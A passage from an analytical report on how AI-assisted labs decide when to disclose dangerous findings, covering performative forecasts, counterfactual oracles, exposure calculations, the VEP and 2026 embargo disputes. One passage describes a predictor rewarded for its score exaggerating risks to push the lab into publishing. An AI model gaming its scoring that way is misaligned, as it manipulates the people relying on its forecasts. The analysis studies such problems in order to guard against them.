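Searchers may also react only when the forecast passes a threshold. Suppose a large team will join the search only if it expects to succeed, so the chance of rediscovery is 20% if the announced forecast is below 50% and 80% if it is higher. Forecasts of 20% and 80% would then both match the actual chance. Each has an expected Brier score of 0.16, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

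Calibration would not reveal the damage. If the laboratory announced 80% for each of 100 such findings, others would reach about 80 of them, and the record would look perfect. If it announced 20%, they would reach about 20, and the record would look equally good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain practically indistinguishable from accurate ones. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues worry that a system with several self-fulfilling answers could choose among futures, even if all its predictions were correct.

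Harm forecasts are often self-defeating instead, because a frightening one prompts defenders to act. For questions about future risks, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Such questions may have no self-consistent answer. If an attack has an 80% chance when the public forecast is below 50%, and a 20% chance otherwise, every forecast is wrong because the chance drops suddenly. If the chance fell gradually, as 0.8 − 0.6q for a forecast q, a forecast of 50% would be correct.

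### Which number to report

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat the released number as an intervention, as in the guardrail. The program around the predictor looks for a value of q that matches its own consequences:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y|x) = q))

If several values qualify, the program chooses by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the value with the lower predicted harm. If none qualifies, it can choose the value that comes closest. The predictor plays no part in the choice. The lower-harm rule would select 20% in the tipping example and would have to select 50% in the gradual example.

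This method needs a good estimate of how searchers will react, but there is little data on that. If the real tipping point were 15% instead of 50%, the cautious-looking announcement of 20% would produce an 80% chance of rediscovery. In the gradual example, the method makes the published number correct, but publishing it still raises the chance from 20% to 50%. If the laboratory made rediscovery itself the harmful event in the guardrail, the guardrail would allow this rise, because it is 1.39 in log-odds, just below the threshold of 1.5 used earlier.

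A *counterfactual oracle* forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed training one with "erasure events". With a small probability, the system hides an answer from everyone and scores it automatically once the outcome is known. Answers that people read earn no reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers. Its best strategy is to forecast what happens when the answer stays hidden, which gives 20% in both examples.

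Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company's profit was a fixed number. If people saw it, the profit became 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but stayed well above zero for public ones. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

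For a laboratory that plans to keep quiet, a forecast that ignores public reaction sounds ideal. But the training scheme has costs:

- On the occasions when the system hides the answer, the laboratory must decide about a dangerous finding without a forecast. If it makes 40 findings a year and the system hides one answer in 20, this happens twice a year, and those two cases are all the oracle learns from.
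- After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. This rules out cross-checks between models in exactly the cases that provide the training signal.
- The automatic process must learn the true outcome, which it can't do if an attacker rediscovers the finding and says nothing.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids the first drawback by placing the erasures only in the model world that the system uses for planning, so people always receive the answer.

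A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, but in that case the laboratory might still publish the finding. Suppose it would publish with 30% probability. An attacker would certainly have the finding within a year if it were published, and would have it with 20% probability if it were withheld. The oracle would then forecast a 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 20% = 44% probability that an attacker has the finding within a year, which is correct neither for publishing nor for withholding.

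Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to forecasting as if nobody will read the answer. Once someone reads it, that assumption is false, and the forecast describes a situation that no longer exists. Heitzig proposes reporting a range instead. For a simple question where the chance of the outcome rises gradually with the reported forecast, the range runs from the forecast made as if no answer were given to the value reached by repeatedly correcting for readers' reactions. In the gradual example this is 20% to 50%. If readers act on any single number in that range, the chance of rediscovery is between 32% and 50%, which is still within the range.

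The table shows what each method would report.

| Method | Gradual reaction | Tipping point at one half |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent value, lower harm preferred | 50% | 20% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 20% | 20% |
| Heitzig's range | 20% to 50% | 20% |

Heitzig's range for the tipping example omits 80% because corrections starting from 20% never reach it. A range that included every self-consistent value would run from 20% to 80%. A fixed rule determines both ranges, so the oracle cannot exploit a choice between values. But a laboratory could not use a range that wide to determine how long it can stay silent, and publishing even the narrower range would attract searchers.

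### Withholding as an action and as evidence

All these methods rely on forecasts of what an action would cause. Forecasts based on a laboratory's own records can be misleading, because laboratories tend to publish harmless findings and withhold dangerous ones, as Anthropic did in 2026.

Suppose a laboratory has made 200 findings, half of them minor and half serious, with these invented results:

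| Kind of finding | Published | Harm within a year, if published | Withheld | Harm within a year, if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 90 | 2% | 10 | 1% |
| Serious | 10 | 40% | 90 | 15% |
| All, as recorded | 100 | 5.8% | 100 | 13.6% |

For each kind of finding, publication does more harm than withholding. If the laboratory had published all 200, harm would have followed in 21% of cases, and if it had withheld them all, in 8%. In the bottom row, harm is more than twice as common among withheld findings, but these are the findings that the laboratory *chose* to withhold, so the comparison does not measure the effect of withholding.

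A predictor that treats withholding as evidence makes the same mistake in a single case. It takes the laboratory's secrecy as a sign that the finding is dangerous and raises its estimate of harm. Under do(withhold), the decision to withhold is not evidence of how dangerous the finding already was, so only the effects of withholding should change the estimate.

Outsiders, however, are right to treat withholding as evidence. If they know the laboratory's habits, learning that it is withholding a finding should raise their estimate of the chance that the finding is serious from 50% to 90%, since 90 of the 100 withheld findings are serious. If a laboratory hides only dangerous results, searchers who learn that a hidden result exists can therefore infer that it is worth the effort to find.

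The same selection can bias rediscovery records. Bugcrowd's most serious category has a lower share of duplicates, which suggests that severe flaws are often harder to find. If a laboratory mostly withholds severe flaws, its withheld findings will tend to take longer to be rediscovered, and secrecy will appear to cause the delay even if it has no effect.

Comparing findings of the same severity corrects the table above, but only if the laboratory recorded its severity rating before it decided. It must also record any other reason for the decision, such as a rumour that a rival was close, because an unrecorded reason can distort the comparison in the same way. For minor flaws, where the choice matters little, a laboratory could pick the length of the embargo at random, say 60 or 90 days. Any difference in rediscovery would then come from the embargo or from chance. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly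 suggest judging an oracle's advice on research funding by funding the project it recommends along with one picked at random and comparing the results.

### One private forecast for each option

In practice, the predictor should still make one interventional forecast for each disclosure option, but each question should also specify who will see the forecast. One question might be, *"If the laboratory keeps the finding and this forecast to itself until 30 June 2027, will anyone else reach the finding by then?"* Another would ask what happens if the laboratory briefs the software's maker, and a third would ask what happens if it announces that a flaw exists.

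*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why this works. A correct forecast exists again if the forecaster conditions on observed facts that make the outcome independent of the forecast. Here, those facts are the laboratory's action and the secrecy of the forecast. A private forecast can affect searchers mainly by changing what the laboratory does, which the question already specifies. The chance of rediscovery is then 20% whether the predictor answers 10% or 60%, so 20% is the only correct answer.

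The separation fails if the forecast leaks, so the option should include that risk. In the gradual example, if outsiders have a 10% chance of learning of the finding and the forecast, which would raise the chance of rediscovery to 50%, the forecast for staying silent should be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%. The option also has to be specific, because a laboratory that briefs ten more people after an alarming forecast has chosen a different action from the one in the question.

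Even then, the laboratory can score only one of the forecasts, because it takes only one action. The 2025 paper on conditional forecasts proves that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts in this setting. For example, if the laboratory publishes, attackers will certainly have the finding, and a forecast of 100% earns a perfect Brier score of 0. If it stays silent, a correct forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.16. A predictor rewarded for its score could therefore gain by exaggerating the risk of silence until the laboratory published. The laboratory can use scores to measure and correct the forecasts, but it shouldn't reward the predictor for good scores.

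The forecasts should be visible only to people who are allowed to see the finding. A forecast that someone will probably find a flaw in a certain server's login code within three months reveals that the flaw exists, where it is and roughly how hard it is to find. Prediction markets would be a poor way to improve the estimate, because they work by making the forecast public. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which studies such markets, argues that a forecast changes behaviour when it becomes common knowledge that people can organise around.

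The laboratory can publish a hash of its forecast and keep this secrecy if it adds a long random string to the forecast before hashing. Without the string, anyone could hash all 101 whole-number percentages and see which one matches. A new hash also reveals that the laboratory has found something. One more entry on a list of thousands reveals little, but an entry on a separate list for the gravest findings would reveal that the laboratory had made one. The laboratory can safely reveal the rediscovery forecast when it publishes the finding in full, since the forecast can no longer lead anyone to it.

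## Turning the estimates into a disclosure decision

Even with a private forecast for each option, someone has to choose between the options. A small calculation shows how much of that choice the forecasts can settle. Suppose a laboratory has found a flaw in a widely used program. Three numbers describe its position:

- h is the harm attackers do per month while they have the finding and no fix is in place. It rises with uplift.
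- D is the number of months the maker needs to produce a fix and get it installed.
- v is the rediscovery rate per month.

If the laboratory publishes everything at once, attackers have the finding for all D months, so the expected harm is h × D. If it tells only the maker, attackers have the finding only if they reach it themselves before the fix arrives. The chance that they have done so by month t is 1 − exp(−vt), and adding up these chances over the D months gives the expected exposure, in months:

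D − (1 − exp(−vD))/v

If the laboratory tells nobody, no one works on a fix, and the flaw stays usable until the program is due for replacement in month H. The formula is the same, with H in place of D.

The table gives the expected exposure for a three-month fix and a 24-month silence. The lower rate comes from RAND's records and the higher one from Samba's duplicate reports.

| Option | Exposure at v = 0.0049 | Exposure at v = 0.137 |
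|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 3 months | 3 months |
| Tell defenders first | 0.02 months | 0.54 months |
| Tell nobody for two years | 1.36 months | 17 months |

Telling defenders first is best at both rediscovery rates. It does no more harm than publishing as long as the private fix takes no longer than a public one, because the exposure then starts no earlier and ends no later. The rate matters much more for silence, which is less harmful than publishing at the lower rate and nearly six times as harmful at the higher one. Two years of silence and immediate publication are equally harmful when the chance of rediscovery is about 13% a year. RAND's records support both 5.7% and 13.5% a year, so even these records don't show which option is better.

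The answer also depends on how long the finding is withheld. While rediscovery is still unlikely, the exposure is roughly vH²/2, so doubling the withholding period H roughly quadruples the exposure.

| Length of silence | Yearly chance of rediscovery above which publishing now does less harm |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 45% |
| 2 years | 13% |
| 5 years | 2% |
| 10 years | 0.5% |

These figures are too pessimistic because they treat everyone who rediscovers the flaw as an attacker who keeps quiet. Many finders report the flaw, which starts work on a fix. Suppose the rediscovery rate is 0.137 but only one finder in ten is an attacker. Two years of silence then causes about 0.95 months of exposure instead of 17, which is less than publishing causes. Telling defenders first is still far better, at 0.06 months. Nobody knows the true share of attackers among finders, and duplicate reports can't reveal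 it, because attackers don't send them.

### What uplift decides

The harm per month, h, multiplies every entry in the first table, so it doesn't change how the options rank on harm alone. If the flaw were ten times as dangerous, all three options would cause ten times as much harm. On this comparison, the choice of how to withhold a finding depends on the rediscovery rate, not on uplift.

Uplift matters once publication has benefits, such as letting other researchers check and extend the work. Let b be the value of having the finding public for one month, in the same units as h. Telling defenders first delays those benefits by three months. Publishing at once is better if h is below 1.01 × b at the lower rediscovery rate, and below 1.22 × b at the higher one. The threshold barely changes even though the two rates differ 28-fold, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether the harm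 exceeds the benefit. For the lattice results in November 2026, h was close to zero, so an accurate forecast of rediscovery would not have strengthened the case for publishing.

The cancellation also assumes that a month of exposure does the same harm whether attackers got the finding from publication or rediscovery. Publication gives the finding to all attackers, while rediscovery may give it to a single intelligence service that uses it sparingly. If publication were six times as harmful per month, withholding the finding for two years would be slightly less harmful than publishing it, even at the higher rate. This is a reason to forecast uplift separately for each type of attacker.

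Uplift matters again when a laboratory has many findings and makers can repair only a few at a time. Suppose finding A has a harm of 1 per month and the higher rediscovery rate, while finding B has a harm of 10 per month and the lower rate. Delaying A's repair by an extra three months adds about 1.4 to the expected harm, while delaying B's adds about 0.65. The maker should therefore repair A first, although B would do ten times as much damage if exploited. Anthropic's dashboard shows more than 30,000 findings still waiting for outside review, so setting the order of repair may be the most useful application of these forecasts.

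### When the forecast is wrong

Language models tend to predict that scientific advances will happen later than they do, in some tests by about a year. Suppose a predictor forecasts that an open-weight model able to find the flaw will arrive in 20 months, and that the rediscovery rate will then jump from 0.0049 to 0.137 per month. Staying silent for two years would lead to an expected 2.2 months of exposure, compared with 3 months for publishing. But if the forecast is a year too late and the model arrives after 8 months, staying silent leads to 9.9 months of exposure, more than three times as much as publishing.

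The same error does not affect a laboratory that told defenders first, because its fix is ready in month 3, before the jump under either forecast. The expected exposure is 0.02 months in both cases.

A safety margin is enough if the forecast rediscovery time, minus the largest error the laboratory considers plausible, still covers the repair. With a forecast of 20 months and a possible error of 12, eight months remain, which is plenty for a three-month fix. With a forecast of 10 months and the same error, no time remains, so the laboratory shouldn't use the estimate to set its schedule. It should plan as if the rate had already jumped, and keep the forecast only to score it later.

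The decision is more sensitive to errors in the rate itself. Two years of silence beats publishing at v = 0.0049, but no longer does once the rate is 2.3 times as high, and RAND's two figures differ by a factor of about 2.5. To justify that silence, a predictor would have to be more accurate than the best historical data, and nobody can show that it is for a kind of finding it has never been scored on.

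A laboratory can let a forecast shorten its disclosure schedule on fairly weak evidence, but it should require a scored record of past forecasts before letting one lengthen the schedule, because the damage from a forecast that puts rediscovery too late can go unnoticed.

### Findings that nobody can patch

Telling defenders first works because the fix ends the exposure. Some findings have no fix, such as a biological method that relies on how living cells behave. Once attackers have such a method, the exposure continues indefinitely, and secrecy can only delay its start. The average delay is 1/v, which is 17 years at the lower rate and about 7 months at the higher one.

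If the next finder would publish, the choice between publishing and withholding depends on uplift, and the rediscovery rate affects only how much is at stake. Publishing brings forward the harm and the benefit by the same number of months, so it is worthwhile only if b is greater than h, whatever v is. Briefing a few defenders can still help if they can lower h, for instance by preparing a test or a treatment, but each person briefed could leak the finding.

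Cipher weaknesses fall between these cases because people can replace the cipher, and D is then the time the replacement takes. Nobody has measured a rate for ciphers, so the table uses the software rates only to show the scale.

| Time to replace the cipher | Exposure at v = 0.0049 | Exposure at v = 0.137 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the companies' own target, mid-2027) | 0.1 months | 2.5 months |
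| 4 years (the first US deadline, 2030) | 5 months | 41 months |
| 9 years (the final US deadline, 2035) | 24 months | 101 months |

These figures understate the harm, because replacing the cipher doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already stored. They also depend on defenders being able to work in secret, which is impossible here. Nearly everyone who runs a computer system has to replace the cipher, and warning all of them amounts to a public announcement.

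In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose something in between, announcing that the weaknesses existed but withholding the methods. This shortens the replacement time D but raises the rediscovery rate v. While rediscovery is still unlikely, the exposure is roughly proportional to v × D², so halving D reduces it unless v rises about fourfold or more. For example, if v starts at 0.0049 a month and D at four years, quadrupling v and halving D lowers the exposure from 5.2 months to 4.9.

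A laboratory can also lower v. The two companies said they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This removes some of the most likely rediscoverers, the people using the same models, but doesn't affect anyone using a different model. The companies also tightened security around their most capable models. A stolen finding gives attackers the same advantage as a rediscovered one, so the rate of theft adds to v. At RAND's lower rate, a 7.5% yearly chance of theft would be enough to make two years of silence worse than publishing.

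### How the US government weighs the same choice

The US government has made decisions of this kind for years through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which several agencies decide together whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying and other operations. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, describes the principle that the government should disclose a flaw when the interest in repairing it exceeds the interest in exploiting it. The public learned of the process after allegations that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw and not disclosed it.

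Herr and colleagues explain that keeping a flaw secret is riskier if someone else is likely to find it and use it against Americans. To weigh this risk against the value of secrecy, the formula can include a benefit g for each month the government can use the flaw. If the flaw becomes useless to the government as soon as it tells the maker, keeping the flaw secret for two years is worthwhile when g is more than about 6% of h at the lower rediscovery rate, or more than about 68% at the higher one.

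In 2017 Clary argued from RAND's figures that if the software flaws the government held lasted as long as those in the study, prompt disclosure would bring little benefit, and agencies acting in good faith would seldom vote for it. At the rediscovery rate suggested by Samba's duplicates, the same argument would favour disclosure unless a flaw was almost as valuable to the government as it was dangerous to the public.

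Clary also noted that RAND's count leaves out the flaws that foreign agencies find and keep secret, which are the ones that worry the government's critics. RAND's estimate could therefore be too high or too low. Foreign agencies may search different software, so their finds may overlap little with American ones. But hackers have also stolen government tools, as in the leak by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Herr and colleagues looked at five serious flaws from that leak and found that one had already been caught in use and repaired. They warn against reading much into that 20% rate, because nobody knows how the five compare with the rest of the NSA's collection.

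*To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) argues that the process lacks accountability, transparency and public trust. According to an essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, reformers want private-sector members, agreed standards, shorter retention and more frequent reassessment. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the process must change because AI will find many more flaws. Frequent reassessment matters most if rediscovery rates jump when a new model comes out, because a decision to keep a flaw secret can become wrong within a week.

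A laboratory faces a version of this conflict when it reports to a government, because the same government defends its citizens' computers and breaks into other people's. Telling the government isn't quite the same as telling defenders, so the laboratory should also arrange for the people who can repair the flaw to hear about it, and agree on when that will happen.

### The dispute over embargoes

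For ordinary software, telling defenders first usually means a 90-day embargo, and the deadline keeps D from growing. At the higher rediscovery rate, a fix that takes three months leaves 0.54 months of exposure, and one that takes six leaves 1.9. At that rate, a maker would have to finish in about 17 days to keep exposure as low as a three-month fix does at RAND's rate.

In spring 2026, some maintainers went further and considered dropping embargoes for flaws found with AI. Jacob Bachmeyer, writing on the open-source security mailing list, argued for refusing them because someone else may have found the same flaw with the same tools and kept quiet, and a single attacker with a similar model is enough to put users at risk. Willy Tarreau, who maintains stable versions of the Linux kernel, wrote that "embargoes now play against security", since users stay exposed while nobody acts. Tarreau had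 begun to merge and release fixes quickly, leaving needless details out of the public notes.

At the higher rate, publication is better than a three-month embargo if working in the open cuts the time to a fix to less than about 16 days. At the lower rate, the fix would have to take less than 16 hours. Tarreau also described up to three reports of the same kernel bug within two days. If attackers found such bugs as fast as the reporters did, with a typical wait of two days, the embargo would reduce exposure only from 3 months to 2.93, and publication would be better if working in the open brought the fix more than two days sooner.

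Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for large open-source projects with a 90-day limit, gave three practical reasons to go public at once. Handling so many reports in private was causing accidents that broke embargoes early, developers were already putting embargoed reports into public AI services, and open reports let more people help with the repairs. All three suggest that an embargo now has greater drawbacks than it used to. The first two also raise the chance of a leak, and the extra help with repairs shortens D.

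Opponents of the change mainly doubt that attackers have these flaws. Colleagues had told Stanley that AI searches are slow and expensive, so the claim that anyone could repeat one would apply to every flaw, since someone with enough time and money can find any of them. Joshua Peisach illustrated the danger of publicity with Dirty Frag, a flaw whose finders published it on GitHub and on its own website before a patch existed, after its embargo had reportedly failed. Even Tarreau thought the claim that AI-found bugs aren't secret was only "99.9% true", because a skilled person may have guided the tool to something others would miss. But Tarreau added that most bug reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional.

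Publication can also discourage people from reporting. A reporter writing as ROI AI had sent a dozen flaws to the OpenStack cloud software project and believed that people were exaggerating the number of duplicate reports. After the project made one of the serious flaws public, the reporter wrote that they would not have reported it if they had been warned that this would happen. If enough finders reacted this way, the rule would leave more flaws unrepaired.

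The most important reply came from Douglas Bagnall of the Samba project, who pointed out that AI also makes it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time. This is a reason to coordinate fixes even if the flaw is no longer secret. If, for example, installing a fix takes a month when it arrives without warning and a week when distributors have prepared, preparation saves about three weeks of exposure, however many attackers already knew about the flaw. Bagnall also noted that the answer may depend on the product. Some engineers spend their careers planning upgrades to large cloud systems, while desktop programs often update themselves.

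The Linux kernel project treats AI-found bugs as public, but its *Security bugs* documentation page tells people to offer the program that triggers such a bug to maintainers privately rather than publish it. For bugs that are still secret, the kernel team will hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to allow for testing and a coordinated release. These rules keep D short while withholding the part of the finding that would save an attacker the most work.

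These rules are based on experience with flaws that ordinary tools find in the first few attempts. They give little guidance on a flaw that a restricted model needed a thousand runs to find, because v may be far lower for such a flaw until a comparable model becomes public. A laboratory can use its own repeated searches to decide which kind of flaw it has.

The PHP flaws of 2026 show how the longer route works. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of private work with maintainers, researchers and security companies. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that the group almost kept the flaws secret until the release, but the process broke down at the end, and many websites went offline as a precaution. At a rediscovery rate of 0.137 a month, the chance of a rediscovery during a ten-week embargo is 27%, so Wiz's independent discovery of both flaws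 was not very surprising.

*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the general procedure that OpenAI then proposed. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI models try to get around it. Organisations that need a head start learn of the flaw next, followed by governments and then a wider group of distributors and operators, before the public release. Whether an organisation hears early depends on whether it protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep a secret.

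OpenAI asked for advice on how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks, and the formula gives a rough answer. Suppose that each of 50 extra organisations has a 0.2% chance per month of leaking the flaw, which adds 0.1 to the monthly rate. Over a three-month fix, the expected exposure rises by 0.40 months at the lower rediscovery rate and by 0.31 months at the higher one. Telling these organisations is worthwhile if their preparation shortens the exposure after release by more than 12 days at the lower rate, or about 10 days at the higher one.

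### Who decides, and when to decide again

A predictor can estimate v and parts of h, but it can't determine how much a month of better science is worth against a hospital's stolen records. People have to make that judgement and answer for it. A company that sells AI models has an interest in the outcome, since a dramatic finding advertises its model and an embarrassing one may not. So the people who decide should include some who gain nothing from publicity, and all of them should see the predictor's estimates alongside those of outside reviewers.

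When a maintainer exists, they are the natural choice to decide when to disclose, and OpenAI's plan gives maintainers the final call. Ciphers and biological methods have no maintainer, so the decision falls to governments and expert groups. In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and repairing flaws that AI has found. *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) describes it as an attempt to centralise this work. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the clearinghouse to help organisations choose what to repair first.

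Whoever decides should write down enough for someone else to check the decision later:

- the exact questions put to the predictor, its answers, and any estimates from people or other models
- the assumed time to a fix, so that the laboratory can score it too
- the rediscovery rate at which the choice would have been different
- the option chosen, the reasons, and the name of the person responsible
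- the date of the next review, and the events that would bring it forward

The break-even rate is the most useful of these. If a laboratory stayed silent because it estimated a 4% yearly chance of rediscovery against a break-even of 13%, a reviewer can see that the estimate could be too low by a factor of three without changing the decision.

OpenAI's plan calls for a new timeline if attackers use the flaw, if it leaks, if a public patch reveals it, or if the repair stalls. The calculation suggests a few more:

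| Event | What it changes | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A comparable public or open-weight model comes out | v rises for everyone at once | Repeat the search with that model and shorten the deadline |
| A second party reports the finding | At least one outsider has it, and v was probably too low | Assume that others have it too |
| The fix slips from three months to six | Exposure rises more than threefold at either rate | Give the maker more help, or publish a way to reduce the risk |
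| Someone shows a cheaper way to use the finding | h rises | Move it up the order of repair |

Months without a report from anyone else also suggest that a finding is hard to rediscover, but less strongly than they seem to, because some finders may keep quiet. Suppose again that a finding has a 40% chance of being easy, with a rediscovery rate of 0.6 a month, and is otherwise hard, with a rate of 0.0049. After three months without a report, the chance that it is easy falls to 10% if every finder would have reported it, but only to 21% if half would have kept quiet. The laboratory may then extend an embargo a little, but it shouldn't treat the silence as proof that nobody else has the finding.
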